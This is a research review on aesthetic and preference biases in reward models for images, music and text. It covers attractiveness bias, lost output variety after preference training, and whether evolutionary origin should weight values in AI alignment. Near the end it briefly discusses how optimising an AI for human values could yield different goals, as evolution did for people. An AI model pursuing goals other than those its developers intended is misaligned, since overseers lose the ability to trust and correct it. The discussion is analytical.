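Beauty affects the scores that image reward models give. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. They told participants that the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were photographs of real people. Some participants ranked the images by fidelity or quality, and others by aesthetic preference. Everyone then rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

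Of the two real photographs in each set, participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they rated as more attractive. This happened whether they were asked to rank by quality (p = 0.0018) or by aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006), and the effect was larger for aesthetic preference (p = 0.028). None of the real photographs had a blur label, so differences in technical quality are an unlikely explanation. However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, and ranking a face highly may have made it seem more attractive.

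Mannering and colleagues then used these choices to simulate a leaderboard like those that rank image generators by users' votes. They matched AI-generated faces with an average attractiveness of 67.9 against real faces averaging 34.1. Over 10,000 runs, the AI-generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons. In a second simulation, the real faces were more attractive, by 63.5 to 53.7, and finished about 12 points ahead. The researchers chose these match-ups to show that a leaderboard could be distorted, so the 124-point gap does not measure the error in any existing leaderboard.

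Reward models show the same tendency. Mannering and colleagues edited 100 faces along 40 attributes, such as age, hair colour and attractiveness, and measured how closely each model's score followed the strength of the edit. Attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score for four of the five preference models: 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. For ImageReward the correlation was 0.30, behind three other attributes. Attractiveness was not among the five strongest correlates for either of the two controls, CLIP and an aesthetic predictor.

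An edit meant to change attractiveness may also change age, make-up or image quality, so these correlations probably overstate the effect of attractiveness alone. On unedited photographs, HPSv3's scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness in each of two collections. Attractiveness therefore accounts for about 12% of the variation in those scores, which is still a lot for something that wasn't in the prompt.

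Whether this counts as overweighting depends on what the raters were asked and how the score is used. If raters were asked to rank faces by aesthetic preference and chose the attractive ones, a reward model that does the same has learned their taste correctly. If the score is supposed to measure image quality, or the user wants a plain face, attractiveness has too much influence. Mannering and colleagues propose that attractiveness should affect the score only when the prompt asks for it.

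### Function or agreement

These models reward attractive faces and penalise deliberately rough pictures. The difference may come from function, since the response to faces probably evolved through mate choice, while a taste for blurred photographs serves no purpose that natural selection could have favoured. It may also come from agreement, since people's tastes in faces are much more alike than their tastes in abstract art. The contrast between the two studies fits both explanations, but other results do more to distinguish between them.

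HPSv3's largest penalty in the photographic test was for the faults of analogue film. Photography is too recent for natural selection to have produced a liking or dislike for film grain. The large penalty is what one would expect if HPSv3 had learned whatever its raters broadly agreed on. The dislike may still serve a function if it comes from an evolved preference for a clear view, but one could find a function behind almost any popular taste this way.

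Facial expressions provide another test, because recognising anger or fear in a face is useful. Guo and colleagues generated pictures of happy people and edited only the emotion, making it negative. They then gave reward models a prompt describing the negative emotion and checked whether the edited picture scored higher than the original.

| Model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
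| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

Angry faces scored low even though recognising anger is useful. People may also have evolved to enjoy smiling faces, so function could explain why the errors favour happiness. But it cannot explain why HPSv2 was right about anger 70% of the time and HPSv3 only 19%, since the raters for both models had the same evolutionary history. The models differ in their data and design.

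Reward models also differ in the colours and lighting they favour. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Follow-Your-Preference*, used nine reward models to choose training pairs for generators that fill in missing parts of a picture. Training with HPSv2 led to bright, detailed pictures with vivid colours, while training with PickScore led to dim, simple ones with muted colours. They based this description on looking at examples. If it is right, a shared evolved taste for bright colours cannot explain both results. Ma and colleagues also found that a widely used open-source aesthetic predictor strongly favoured oil paintings, so automatic scores for beauty do not inherently penalise paintings.

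The effect of instructions on how faces were ranked is further evidence that function alone does not explain the rankings. Asking about quality instead of aesthetic preference reduced the influence of attractiveness, although the preference for attractive faces had the same evolutionary history in both cases. ImageReward, whose instructions to raters stressed fidelity and match to the prompt, was also the preference model least affected by attractiveness.

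These results favour agreement, the choice of raters and the raters' instructions as explanations, but no experiment varied agreement while holding function constant. Ma and colleagues have trained versions of HPSv3 on three older datasets, and running Guo's prompts on those versions would show how much of the penalty comes from the data. To test the effect of function, one could train a reward model on recordings of lullabies and opera. German listeners agreed about equally on the two, but lullabies more plausibly have an evolutionary function. If function matters by itself, the model should predict listeners' choices better for lullabies.

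PickScore may be consistent with the agreement explanation, even though it strongly favours attractive faces and still tolerates anti-aesthetic prompts. The people who supplied its data could share a taste in faces and also choose an unusual picture when they had asked for one, and a model could learn both preferences from their choices.

### When the user asks for something else

Favouring common taste is a reasonable default. Somebody who types "a dog on a beach" probably wants a pleasant picture, and a generator that produced a blurred, gloomy one would annoy most users. Guo and colleagues accept this, and object mainly to generators that ignore explicit requests. They also discuss the objection that many anti-aesthetic effects are just technical flaws. They reply that only lack of clarity could count as one, and that artists use even that deliberately.

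How well an explicit request works depends on the generator. The table gives two measures by Guo and colleagues for four versions of the Flux generator and for Google's Nano Banana. The first is how far the HPSv3 score fell when the prompt called for an anti-aesthetic picture, with both pictures scored against the ordinary caption. A larger fall suggests the generator followed the prompt more closely. The second, shown in the other columns, is how strongly BLIP detected the requested emotion in the generated face, on a scale from 0 to 1.

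| Generator | Fall in score | Happy | Sad | Angry | Fearful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DanceFlux | 1.1 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| PrefFlux | 2.8 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Flux Dev | 3.2 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Flux Krea | 4.4 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Nano Banana | 9.4 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

DanceFlux is Flux Dev trained further to score highly on HPSv2.1 and match the prompt well. In about 64% of cases, its picture for the anti-aesthetic prompt fitted that prompt no better than its ordinary picture did. It made happy faces reliably, but often made neutral or cheerful faces when the prompt asked for sad or angry ones. Flux Krea also had preference training, but towards the taste of its developers, who wanted to avoid the typical look of AI images. It followed the prompts better than the other Flux models on most of these measures.

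The choice of reward model may matter here. Guo and colleagues also tested a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained to produce images with a high PickScore, and found no significant fall in how often it followed anti-aesthetic prompts (p = 0.57). PickScore was the preference model that did best on those prompts, while HPSv2.1, the reward model for DanceFlux, was the second worst. Two generators are too few to establish a rule, but the results fit the idea that a generator follows anti-aesthetic prompts more reliably when its reward model handles them well.

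Mannering and colleagues show how far optimisation can override a request. They gave three generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and raised each image's HPSv2.1 score by adjusting the random noise it started from. After 20 adjustments, the average attractiveness of one generator's faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, as estimated by a separate model. In related tests with 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and 3 from female to male, and most changes in apparent age made the face look younger.

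Nano Banana can make conventionally attractive pictures and still follow unusual requests. Google has not released the model, so outsiders cannot tell how its training produced this ability. GPT-Image-2, a 2026 generator from OpenAI, also produced an unattractive face when Mannering and colleagues asked for one. Unlike these generators, DanceFlux often does not let users override common taste.

Engineers can also correct the reward model. Mannering and colleagues adjust each score according to the face's estimated attractiveness:

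adjusted score = S + β₀ · A + β₁

Here S is the original score, A is attractiveness, and β₀ and β₁ are numbers fitted to 1,000 images. They are chosen to make the adjusted score as independent of attractiveness as possible while changing the original scores as little as possible. For faces from one generator, this reduced HPSv3's correlation with attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. The method works only if somebody has already identified the bias and built a way to measure it, so it doesn't help a user who likes film grain.

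Shen and colleagues' more general remedy was to average the rankings of several reward models. When HPSv2 favours vivid colours and PickScore favours muted ones, averaging partly cancels the two preferences. Averaging would not remove the preference for attractive faces, because all five preference models that Mannering and colleagues tested share it.

### Reward models for music

There is much less evidence on music. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for music reward models, calls the evaluation of music "under-explored and fragmented". Developers also gather preferences in different ways. MusicRL, a 2024 project, trained a music generator on pairs of clips that people had compared. *MR-FlowDPO* (2025) avoids the need for so much listening by using automatic measures of audio quality, match to the prompt and semantic consistency. *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (2026)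 describes a song generator whose makers collected separate human comparisons for musicality, lyric accuracy and match to the prompt, and trained a reward model for each.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TuneJury*, trained a reward model for music on four public collections of human judgments. In Music Arena, users of a website vote between two generated clips. Paid crowdworkers supplied the comparisons in AIME and MusicPrefs, and the MusicPrefs workers did not see the prompts. For SongEval, professional musicians rated songs on five aesthetic scales, and Kim and colleagues paired songs whose average ratings differed by at least half a point.

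TuneJury, the resulting model, predicted 71% of the choices held back from training. Its accuracy was 91% on the SongEval pairs but only 67% on the AIME pairs. The musicians' judgments look easier to predict mainly because the half-point rule removed the close calls, much as HPSv3's filter did for images. Kim and colleagues also compared six models on 1,340 votes from Music Arena that were not in TuneJury's training data.

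| Model | What it learned from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PAM | No human preferences | 67.1% |
| Audiobox-Aesthetics | Ratings on four aesthetic scales | 67.4% |
| MuQ-Eval | Experts' ratings of generated music | 67.6% |
| TuneJury | Comparisons and musicians' ratings | 71.9% |
| CMI-RM | Human comparisons and many labels from a language model | 73.4% |
| SongEval-RM | Musicians' ratings | 73.9% |

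These figures may be close to the best possible without knowing who is listening. Two of the researchers judged 30 of the pairs and agreed with the recorded vote on 19 and 21 of them, or 63% and 70%. They agreed with each other on 26. Thirty pairs are too few to establish the highest possible accuracy, but if a reward model predicts a stranger's vote about as well as another person can, there is no clear sign that it misses much of what people share.

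It is less clear whether these models detect more than production quality. PAM, which measures audio quality by prompting a general audio model and is not trained on listeners' preferences, scores 67%, and the best model scores only about 7 points higher. Clean sound may therefore account for most of what is predictable in these votes, although PAM could also be detecting musical merits that tend to accompany it. SongEval-RM's advantage suggests that musicians' ratings capture something beyond clean sound. Its correlations of about 0.7 with people's ratings of musicality in two other collections also suggest this, but recording quality may influence those ratings too.

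A reward model can also do well by recognising which generator made a clip. TuneJury's average scores ranked the generators in AIME and MusicPrefs almost exactly as listeners did, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.96. A harder test of musical taste would be to predict which of two clips from the same generator a listener will prefer. TuneJury's agreement with Music Arena votes fell to about 54% in February and March 2026, after its training data ended, and was about 64% in April. Some of that drop comes from votes that are hard to predict at any time, and some from new generators. Kim and colleagues recovered about 5 points by adding a correction for each generator, fitted to about 100 new comparisons.

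TuneJury also underrates real music. In one collection, people rated real music higher for musicality than the output of any of four generators, but TuneJury ranked it third of the five. The model had few examples of real music to learn from, because only one of its sources, AIME, includes any, and the crowdworkers there preferred it to generated music only 59% of the time.

Musical form is probably the clearest omission. TuneJury averages its representation of a recording over time, so it loses most information about how a piece changes, and arena clips typically last only 10 to 30 seconds. A listener may love a Schubert sonata for the way a theme returns, altered, after ten minutes, but neither the clips nor the model's features can represent that preference. They would also miss a ten-minute pattern that served a function, such as a warning call.

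Kim and colleagues found that TuneJury scores noise well below ordinary music, and they suggest using it to filter collections of recordings. This would help remove faulty files, but it might also remove noise music. They did not run a musical version of Guo's experiment, which would have meant asking for deliberately harsh or distorted pieces.

Kim and colleagues also trained a small generator on its own highest-scoring clips. Its average TuneJury score rose from −0.26 to 0.15, while its output moved further from a reference collection of real music. They interpret this as evidence that TuneJury measures a real preference imperfectly. But training a generator to be loud could also raise its score while moving it away from real music, so only listeners could tell whether the new clips were better.

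*Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation* (2026) replaces the trained reward model with a general audio-language model that scores each clip against written criteria. Developers can then add a quality by writing a new criterion instead of collecting more votes. They could ask for harshness or for a theme that returns in altered form, even if only a minority of listeners like these qualities. But the audio-language model must be able to detect the quality, and earlier studies found several biases in such models when they were used to judge speech.

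## Observation of preference datasets and released models

Developers keep most of their preference data private, but enough datasets are public for outsiders to check how often humour, beauty or play comes up and which answers raters chose. For the few models whose developers release every stage of training, researchers can also compare each model's writing before and after preference training.

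### What the comparisons record

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) sorted 6,501 examples from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset for training helpful and harmless chatbots, by the human value each one expressed. They assigned 37% to seeking information for immediate use and 31% to seeking knowledge for deeper understanding. Duty, civility, empathy and well-being each accounted for between 6% and 10%, and justice for 3%. None of the seven categories covers beauty, humour or play. A request for a limerick had to go under another label, so these percentages cannot show how common such requests were.

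The shares are also weak evidence of what raters rewarded. Obi and colleagues trained a classifier on their labels and ran it on the whole dataset, where it assigned 33.8% of the chosen answers and 33.7% of the rejected ones to knowledge. For justice, the figure was 1.76% in both groups. The labels mostly describe the topic of a conversation, which both answers share, while a reward model learns only from how the answers differ.

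Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked at those differences directly in seven datasets. They trained a small network to describe the gap between two answers with about four features out of 32, had a language model put each feature into words, and estimated how much it changed an answer's chance of winning when length was held constant. They distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure, because the paired answers differ in that respect, from the preferences its raters express. These are some of their results:

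| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Witty joke or one-liner instead of advice | +3 | 11% |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | No sexual or intimate role-play | −14 | 9% |
| LMArena | Refusal | −31 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps instead of advice on attitude | +17 | 15% |
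| Community Alignment | Off-the-beaten-path recommendations | −7 | 13% |

Reddit users favoured jokes and informality, but raters for HH-RLHF and for PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values, rated them lower. All these people presumably inherited much the same sense of humour, so the difference must come from who was judging and in what setting. Users of LMArena, a website where people vote between chatbots, favoured intimate role-play, but a taste for sexual content is a poor example of a value without a function.

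The features account for about two-thirds of what a trained reward model can predict, and their link to preferences is only correlational. With 32 features per dataset, the method would also miss a taste that rarely affects which response people choose, such as a liking for half-rhyme.

Other analyses find that formatting has a large influence. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, and traces such biases to their training data. Some public preference data comes from language models rather than directly from people. According to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), this is true of UltraFeedback and the data behind Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, while people judged the answers in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. If a model trained on UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 data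 writes dull poems, human raters may have had little influence on that result.

### What people ask chatbots for

Stories and jokes might be scarce in training data simply because people seldom ask for them. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* divides messages into asking (49%), doing (40%) and expressing (11%), a category that covers personal reflection, exploration and play. The United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, puts games and role-play at 0.4% of messages, which is still 10 million a day, compared with 1.9% for relationships and personal reflection and 4.2% for programming.

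Writing fell from 36% of messages to 24%, and about two-thirds of writing requests involved changing text the user had supplied. Roughly 8% of messages were therefore requests for new text, many of them presumably for emails. These figures cover only ChatGPT, and people who want role-play may use services built for it.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gives a very different impression, using another collection, the public chatbot conversations in WildChat. It sorted short English requests into 26,070 open-ended ones, which have many good answers, and 8,817 others. Creative content made up 58% of the open-ended requests, or about 43% of the total. The filtering favoured brief, self-contained requests, and WildChat's users may differ from ChatGPT's, so neither figure describes chatbot use in general.

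We can also compare what people ask chatbots for with the training data of Olmo 3, another open model from the Allen Institute. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) found 68,674 stories in the data for imitating good answers, 6,876 in the preference data and 3,408 in the data for reinforcement learning, the last stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) gives the sizes of these datasets as about 2.3 million, 200,000 and 105,000 for the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before answering. If both papers counted the same data, stories make up about 3% of each dataset, which is far below the share of creative requests in WildChat but not obviously different from the share in ChatGPT.

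Developers could collect more choices that people make for fun. *Cards Against LLMs* (2026) tests models' sense of humour using logs from an online version of the party game Cards Against Humanity. The players picked the funniest card for their own entertainment, not as paid raters.

### Where training removes variety

Karouzos and colleagues had Olmo 3 answer each prompt 16 times at every stage of training, on 15 tasks from mathematics to fiction. They measured how much the answers differed in meaning using embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured Tülu 3 in a similar way, but only on requests to continue a poem. The table shows the variety left after two of the stages, as a share of the variety before any of this training.

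| Model | After imitating good answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | 38% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 62% | 39% |
| Tülu 3 (70 billion parameters), poems only | 46% | 24% |

Imitation removed the most variety in all three cases. Preference training then removed about a tenth of what remained in Olmo 3 Think, more than a third in Olmo 3 Instruct and nearly half in Tülu 3. The Think version was trained to imitate only two other models, which may be why it had so little variety left to lose. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a contrary result from Liu, in which imitation preserved variety and preference training reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) may explain the conflict, because in its experiments imitation left some models with too little variety and others with too much, depending on the model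 and the data.

Comparing a model just before and just after preference training isolates the effect of that stage better than any other evidence here, but it doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the data. In both Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, the data relied heavily on other models' outputs or judgments. The losses are therefore evidence about preference training as developers practise it, and only weak evidence about human taste.

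If training damaged values without a function more than other values, fiction should lose more variety than practical tasks. In Olmo 3 Think, fiction lost 63% of its variety, close to the 62% average for all 15 tasks, and answers to the value-laden questions in PRISM lost 78%. After training, 16 answers to a school mathematics problem had about as much variety as 1.3 completely different answers, compared with 2.6 for stories. Less variety is often an improvement in mathematics because some of the answers that disappear are wrong, so the same loss may do less harm there than in fiction.

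The stories also improved. A language model judge preferred the trained models' stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time. A version of Olmo 3 made without imitation or preference training kept nearly all its variety in fiction but won only about half its comparisons. Its training never rewarded good stories, so this result doesn't show that better stories have to be more alike.

### A taste for the familiar

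Zhang and colleagues argue that part of the problem lies in raters, who tend to like text that is easy to process and resembles what they have read before. They call this typicality bias, and they model the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x)

leaving out a term for noise. Here r_true is how well answer y really serves prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model would write that answer, and α is the strength of the bias. RLHF multiplies π_ref by exp(r/β) and rescales. Since exp((α/β) · log π_ref) is π_ref raised to the power α/β, the trained model becomes

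π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

When answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the exponent γ changes their relative shares. Suppose a strange poem and a conventional one are equally good, and the starting model writes the conventional one nine times out of ten. If α is 0.57 and β is 0.5, γ is 2.14, and the strange poem's share falls from 10% to 0.9%. A reward model that predicted raters' choices perfectly would cause the same drop, because the bias is in those choices.

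To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. The answer that a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65 for two base models.

This is good evidence that the raters favoured predictable text, but weak evidence of how much sameness results. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability per token (a word or part of one), whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. If raters respond to the average per token, α has to be divided by the number of tokens. For poems of 200 tokens, γ would then be only about 1.006, and the strange poem's share would hardly change. Among equally correct answers, the more predictable one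 may also be clearer, and raters who preferred it for that reason were not biased. HelpSteer's ratings measure helpfulness rather than beauty, so the preference for familiar text may be weaker or stronger when people read poetry for pleasure.

Liking what is familiar may also be part of aesthetic taste. In Brielmann and Dayan's model of aesthetic value, pleasure comes from two sources, ease of processing and learning something new. Raters who compare two poems once can notice how easily each one reads, but not that they would learn nothing new from the hundredth poem of the same kind.

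Near-ties, where a small bias can decide the preference, seem common in open-ended requests. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 people to compare each of 500 pairs of answers, and their choices were often split. Reward models' scores matched average human judgments less well when people disagreed or rated the answers about equally. Some of that drop is expected of any predictor, because the averages vary less among such answers, leaving less to predict.

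### Similar answers from different models

Different finished chatbots can also give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were, on a scale where unrelated texts score 0.1 to 0.2 and identical texts score 1. For the 25 models they describe in detail, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

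Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will look alike even if their ideas differ. They found that answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. The models' answers exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so they are more alike than a shared topic and format would explain, but by much less than the original comparison with unrelated texts suggested.

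Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time, and a sculptor, the next most common image, in 18.4%. Some answers offered several metaphors. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Nobody knows how often people would choose a river, which is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers to find out, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

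Fiction provides a rough human baseline. Hamilton and Mimno asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small Olmo model for 5,000 stories each, using only minimal prompts such as "Write a story". Of the 20,000 stories, 51% had a lighthouse and 26.5% had a character called Elias, a name about 900 times as frequent in these stories as in a collection of contemporary novels. At least one of eleven words, including "lighthouse", "Elias" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88% of the stories. The comparison with novels is imperfect because novelists do not write in response to three-word requests, but amateur stories from Reddit's writing forum used the eleven words about as rarely as the novels did.

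These words were not common in Olmo's public training data either. They occur in 3.0% of the stories for imitation, 8.0% of those in the preference data and 10.9% of those for reinforcement learning. The rise fits the idea that the later stages made lighthouses more common in models' stories, but Hamilton and Mimno counted only the accepted story in each preference pair. If lighthouses were just as common in the rejected stories, the comparisons did not teach the model to prefer them. Hamilton and Mimno also suggest, but have not tested, that developers may have trained models to avoid the copyrighted characters and adult material found in many of the other stories, which would leave quiet tales about lighthouse keepers as the safe choice.

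None of these comparisons between finished chatbots isolates the effect of preference learning. Companies change their training data, reward models, safety rules and default settings all at once, and some train on text from one another's models. Jiang and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

### Getting variety back

Much of the variety is still available to anyone who asks differently. Zhang and colleagues told models to produce several answers together with the probability of each, a method they call verbalized sampling. In creative writing this raised variety to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its usual level. With Tülu 3, it recovered about two-thirds of the original model's variety in poems after preference training, compared with 24% for ordinary requests. People also rated pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

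| | One answer per request | Five answers in a list | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Nearly all the gain for jokes came from asking for five at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) similarly found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or slightly worse than, a plain request for many answers.

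Karouzos and colleagues conclude that prompting alone cannot repair the loss, but the change they tried was stopping the model from reasoning before it answered. Zhang's results suggest that this conclusion is too strong. Rewording a request still has limits. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors that avoided clichés or that most models would not produce, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34% of the answers they could classify. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

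Developers can also change the training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which selects good but rare answers for the preference data, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) instead adjusts a finished model's weights. On a test that asks for unrelated words, six models' ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of their answers before the adjustment, which cut this share by about 10 percentage points.

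Humour probably needs such measures more than most writing, because a joke is much less funny when the listener already knows it. *Comedic Fool's Gold* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Jentzsch and Kersting in which more than 90% of 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT were repeats of the same 25 jokes. The paper's method for training a funnier model therefore adds explicit checks and penalties to a score for how an audience would react.

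### When less variety means a lost value

Variety can drop without training having underweighted anything. If the original model's stories varied because many of them were incoherent, readers lose nothing when those disappear. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) argues that researchers should define diversity by what matters to the people concerned instead of looking for one universal measure. The choice of measure can reverse the result. After training, Olmo 3 Think's stories used a much wider range of words and phrases, but their meanings became more alike.

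A chatbot's usual bedtime story, a gentle, old-fashioned tale about a lighthouse keeper called Elias, may delight someone who asks only once. A parent who asks every night values variety for its own sake and will soon want a different story. A reader with a minority taste, who dislikes such tales, may never get a story she enjoys unless she knows what to ask for. Both the parent and the reader give a value more weight than the model's outputs reflect.

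Ordinary comparisons are badly suited to detecting the parent's wish for varied stories. A rater picks the better of two answers to one request, and can choose a lighthouse story every time even if they would tire of lighthouses after three. Developers could learn about this wish by asking raters to compare two sets of five stories, or by recording one person's choices over several weeks. The same problem affects practical requests. A cook who asks for dinner ideas every evening also wants them to differ, and a varied diet has an obvious biological use.

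## Arguments about whether a value's origin should affect its weight

A chatbot that tells the same kind of bedtime story every night gives variety too little weight only if variety deserves more. The obvious standard is how much the parent and child value it. Some writers think this standard is incomplete, because evolutionary theory might show which of our wants are mistakes, or because people's current tastes are a poor guide to what they will come to love.

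### Defining human values by evolution

Dearnaley (2025), in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, proposes a definition of "human values" as a starting point for AI systems' research. The best-known existing proposal is coherent extrapolated volition, from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI would predict what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and act on the wishes that converge. Dearnaley finds this too loose, since nobody knows whether the process would settle on one answer. He instead defines human values as the evolutionary adaptations that people have "about outcome preferences".

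Dearnaley reasons that natural selection produced our preferences, and that evolutionary psychology aims to explain why we have them and when they misfire. A taste for sugar, for example, misfires where sugar is cheap. He observes that societies let people do as they like when little is at stake, and use warnings and social pressure as the danger grows. In serious cases he would have the AI consider what people would want on reflection, which brings back a limited form of Yudkowsky's proposal. He accepts that evolutionary psychology is immature and expects AI systems to do most of the work of completing it.

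Dearnaley's examples of human values include flowers, parks, seashores, truth and beauty. One commenter doubted that such tastes matter for alignment, because people can satisfy many of them without public policy. Dearnaley replied that people's liking for flowers is reason enough for an AI planning a city to respect it. He added that the liking presumably evolved because flowers grow where there is food to gather. But the planner doesn't need that explanation, because residents would want flowers just as much if biologists found that the liking was an accident of colour vision.

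A true byproduct is a harder test for the definition. If the pianist's love of Schubert is a side effect of hearing, speech and a general reward system, it is not an adaptation, so on a literal reading of the definition it is not a human value. Her playing might even count as a mistake under the theory of errors, as under the scheme that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss. The stakes are low, so the AI would probably leave her alone, but an assistant that merely tolerated her playing would have no reason to help with it, for example by getting the piano tuned.

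Dearnaley could reply that natural selection might have made people ready to love the music they grow up with, so a love of Schubert would qualify as a human value. He would count a tendency that depends on upbringing if the tendency is an adaptation, and he points out that people are not born afraid of particular snakes, but readily learn from others which ones to fear. This is probably the best defense of his definition, but it makes the definition much less informative. Every taste comes from some evolved capacity, so the theory would no longer exclude anything, and the AI would have to watch people to find out what they like.

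The definition also leaves most weights open. Dearnaley holds that evolved intuitions give only a partial ordering, which leaves some outcomes unranked. Human extinction is clearly worse than survival, but our shared intuitions don't determine how much sleep an hour of Schubert is worth. He told a commenter that his definition covers what the great majority share and does not settle the rest. A reward could therefore satisfy the definition whether it gave Schubert a large weight or none. Dearnaley also left open what to do if 2–4% of people had different genes for some value, which matters for music because people's enjoyment of it differs partly for genetic reasons.

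The commenter who had asked about flowers also objected that an AI can understand our tastes without sharing them, and that one which shared them might demand pot plants in its data centre. This is a good point about design, because a planner that wants flowers for their own sake will keep planting them even if everyone gets hay fever, while one that wants residents to have streets they like will stop. Dearnaley's proposal is compatible with the second design, because he thinks an aligned AI's only final goal should be human well-being.

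Commenters also objected that evolved values include ambition, dominance and loyalty to one's own tribe. Dearnaley agreed that copying human drives into an AI would be dangerous. On tribalism, he argued that in a world of eight billion people and nuclear weapons, it makes sense to treat the whole species as the tribe. He may be right, but his argument uses reflection to overrule an evolved value, so even in his own scheme an evolutionary origin is not enough to give a value authority.

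### Valuing music for itself

Yudkowsky's essays support the view that origin is irrelevant. *Thou Art Godshatter* (Yudkowsky, 2007) points out that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness (success in passing on one's genes, including through relatives) before the twentieth century. People enjoy sex without checking whether it can lead to children. In *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow*, Yudkowsky marvels that a process as ruthless as natural selection produced people who love many things other than genes, including artists who sacrifice themselves for their art.

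One argument is that people value music for itself, not as a means to fitness, so whether it ever helped anyone reproduce gives no reason to change its weight. This relies on the unstated premise that what people care about now settles what should count for them. One might doubt that premise, because learning where a taste came from can change it. Someone who learns that a record company paid shops to play her favourite song for months may trust her liking less. A defender can reply that she reacts this way because she already values making up her own mind. Natural selection did not set out to manipulate her, and few people would give up music on hearing that it is a byproduct of evolution. If some would, an AI should respect that as one more of their preferences.

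A bolder version holds that all human values are side effects, because natural selection favoured only the spread of genes and people ended up wanting other things. If so, a love of Schubert has no lower standing than a love of one's children. Parental love is very probably an adaptation, so it is not a side effect in the way a byproduct is. But the conclusion about standing requires only that people who love Schubert or their children are not doing so in order to spread their genes.

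AI safety researchers often cite the same history as a warning. Evolution optimised people for fitness, yet people use contraception, so engineers who optimise an AI for human values may get an AI with different goals. Critics object that natural selection has no fixed target. It favoured pale peppered moths, then dark ones when soot blackened the trees, then pale ones again. "Fitness" only measures how strongly selection favours a trait at a given time. When selection did consistently favour a specific concern, such as care for one's children, people mostly still have it. Engineers can hold their target steady, so an AI might match its target more closely than people match fitness.

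This objection weakens the analogy, but it is weakest for byproducts. If nothing selected for a love of sonatas, that love shows how an optimising process can produce a strong, lasting desire that it never selected for. A steady target doesn't rule this out, because many different rewards can fit the same training behaviour.

Yudkowsky also concludes that human value is complex and fragile. It has many parts that no simple formula captures, and a powerful AI that optimised for all but one of them could ruin the future. *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, and argues that losing any one would remove most of the future's expected value.

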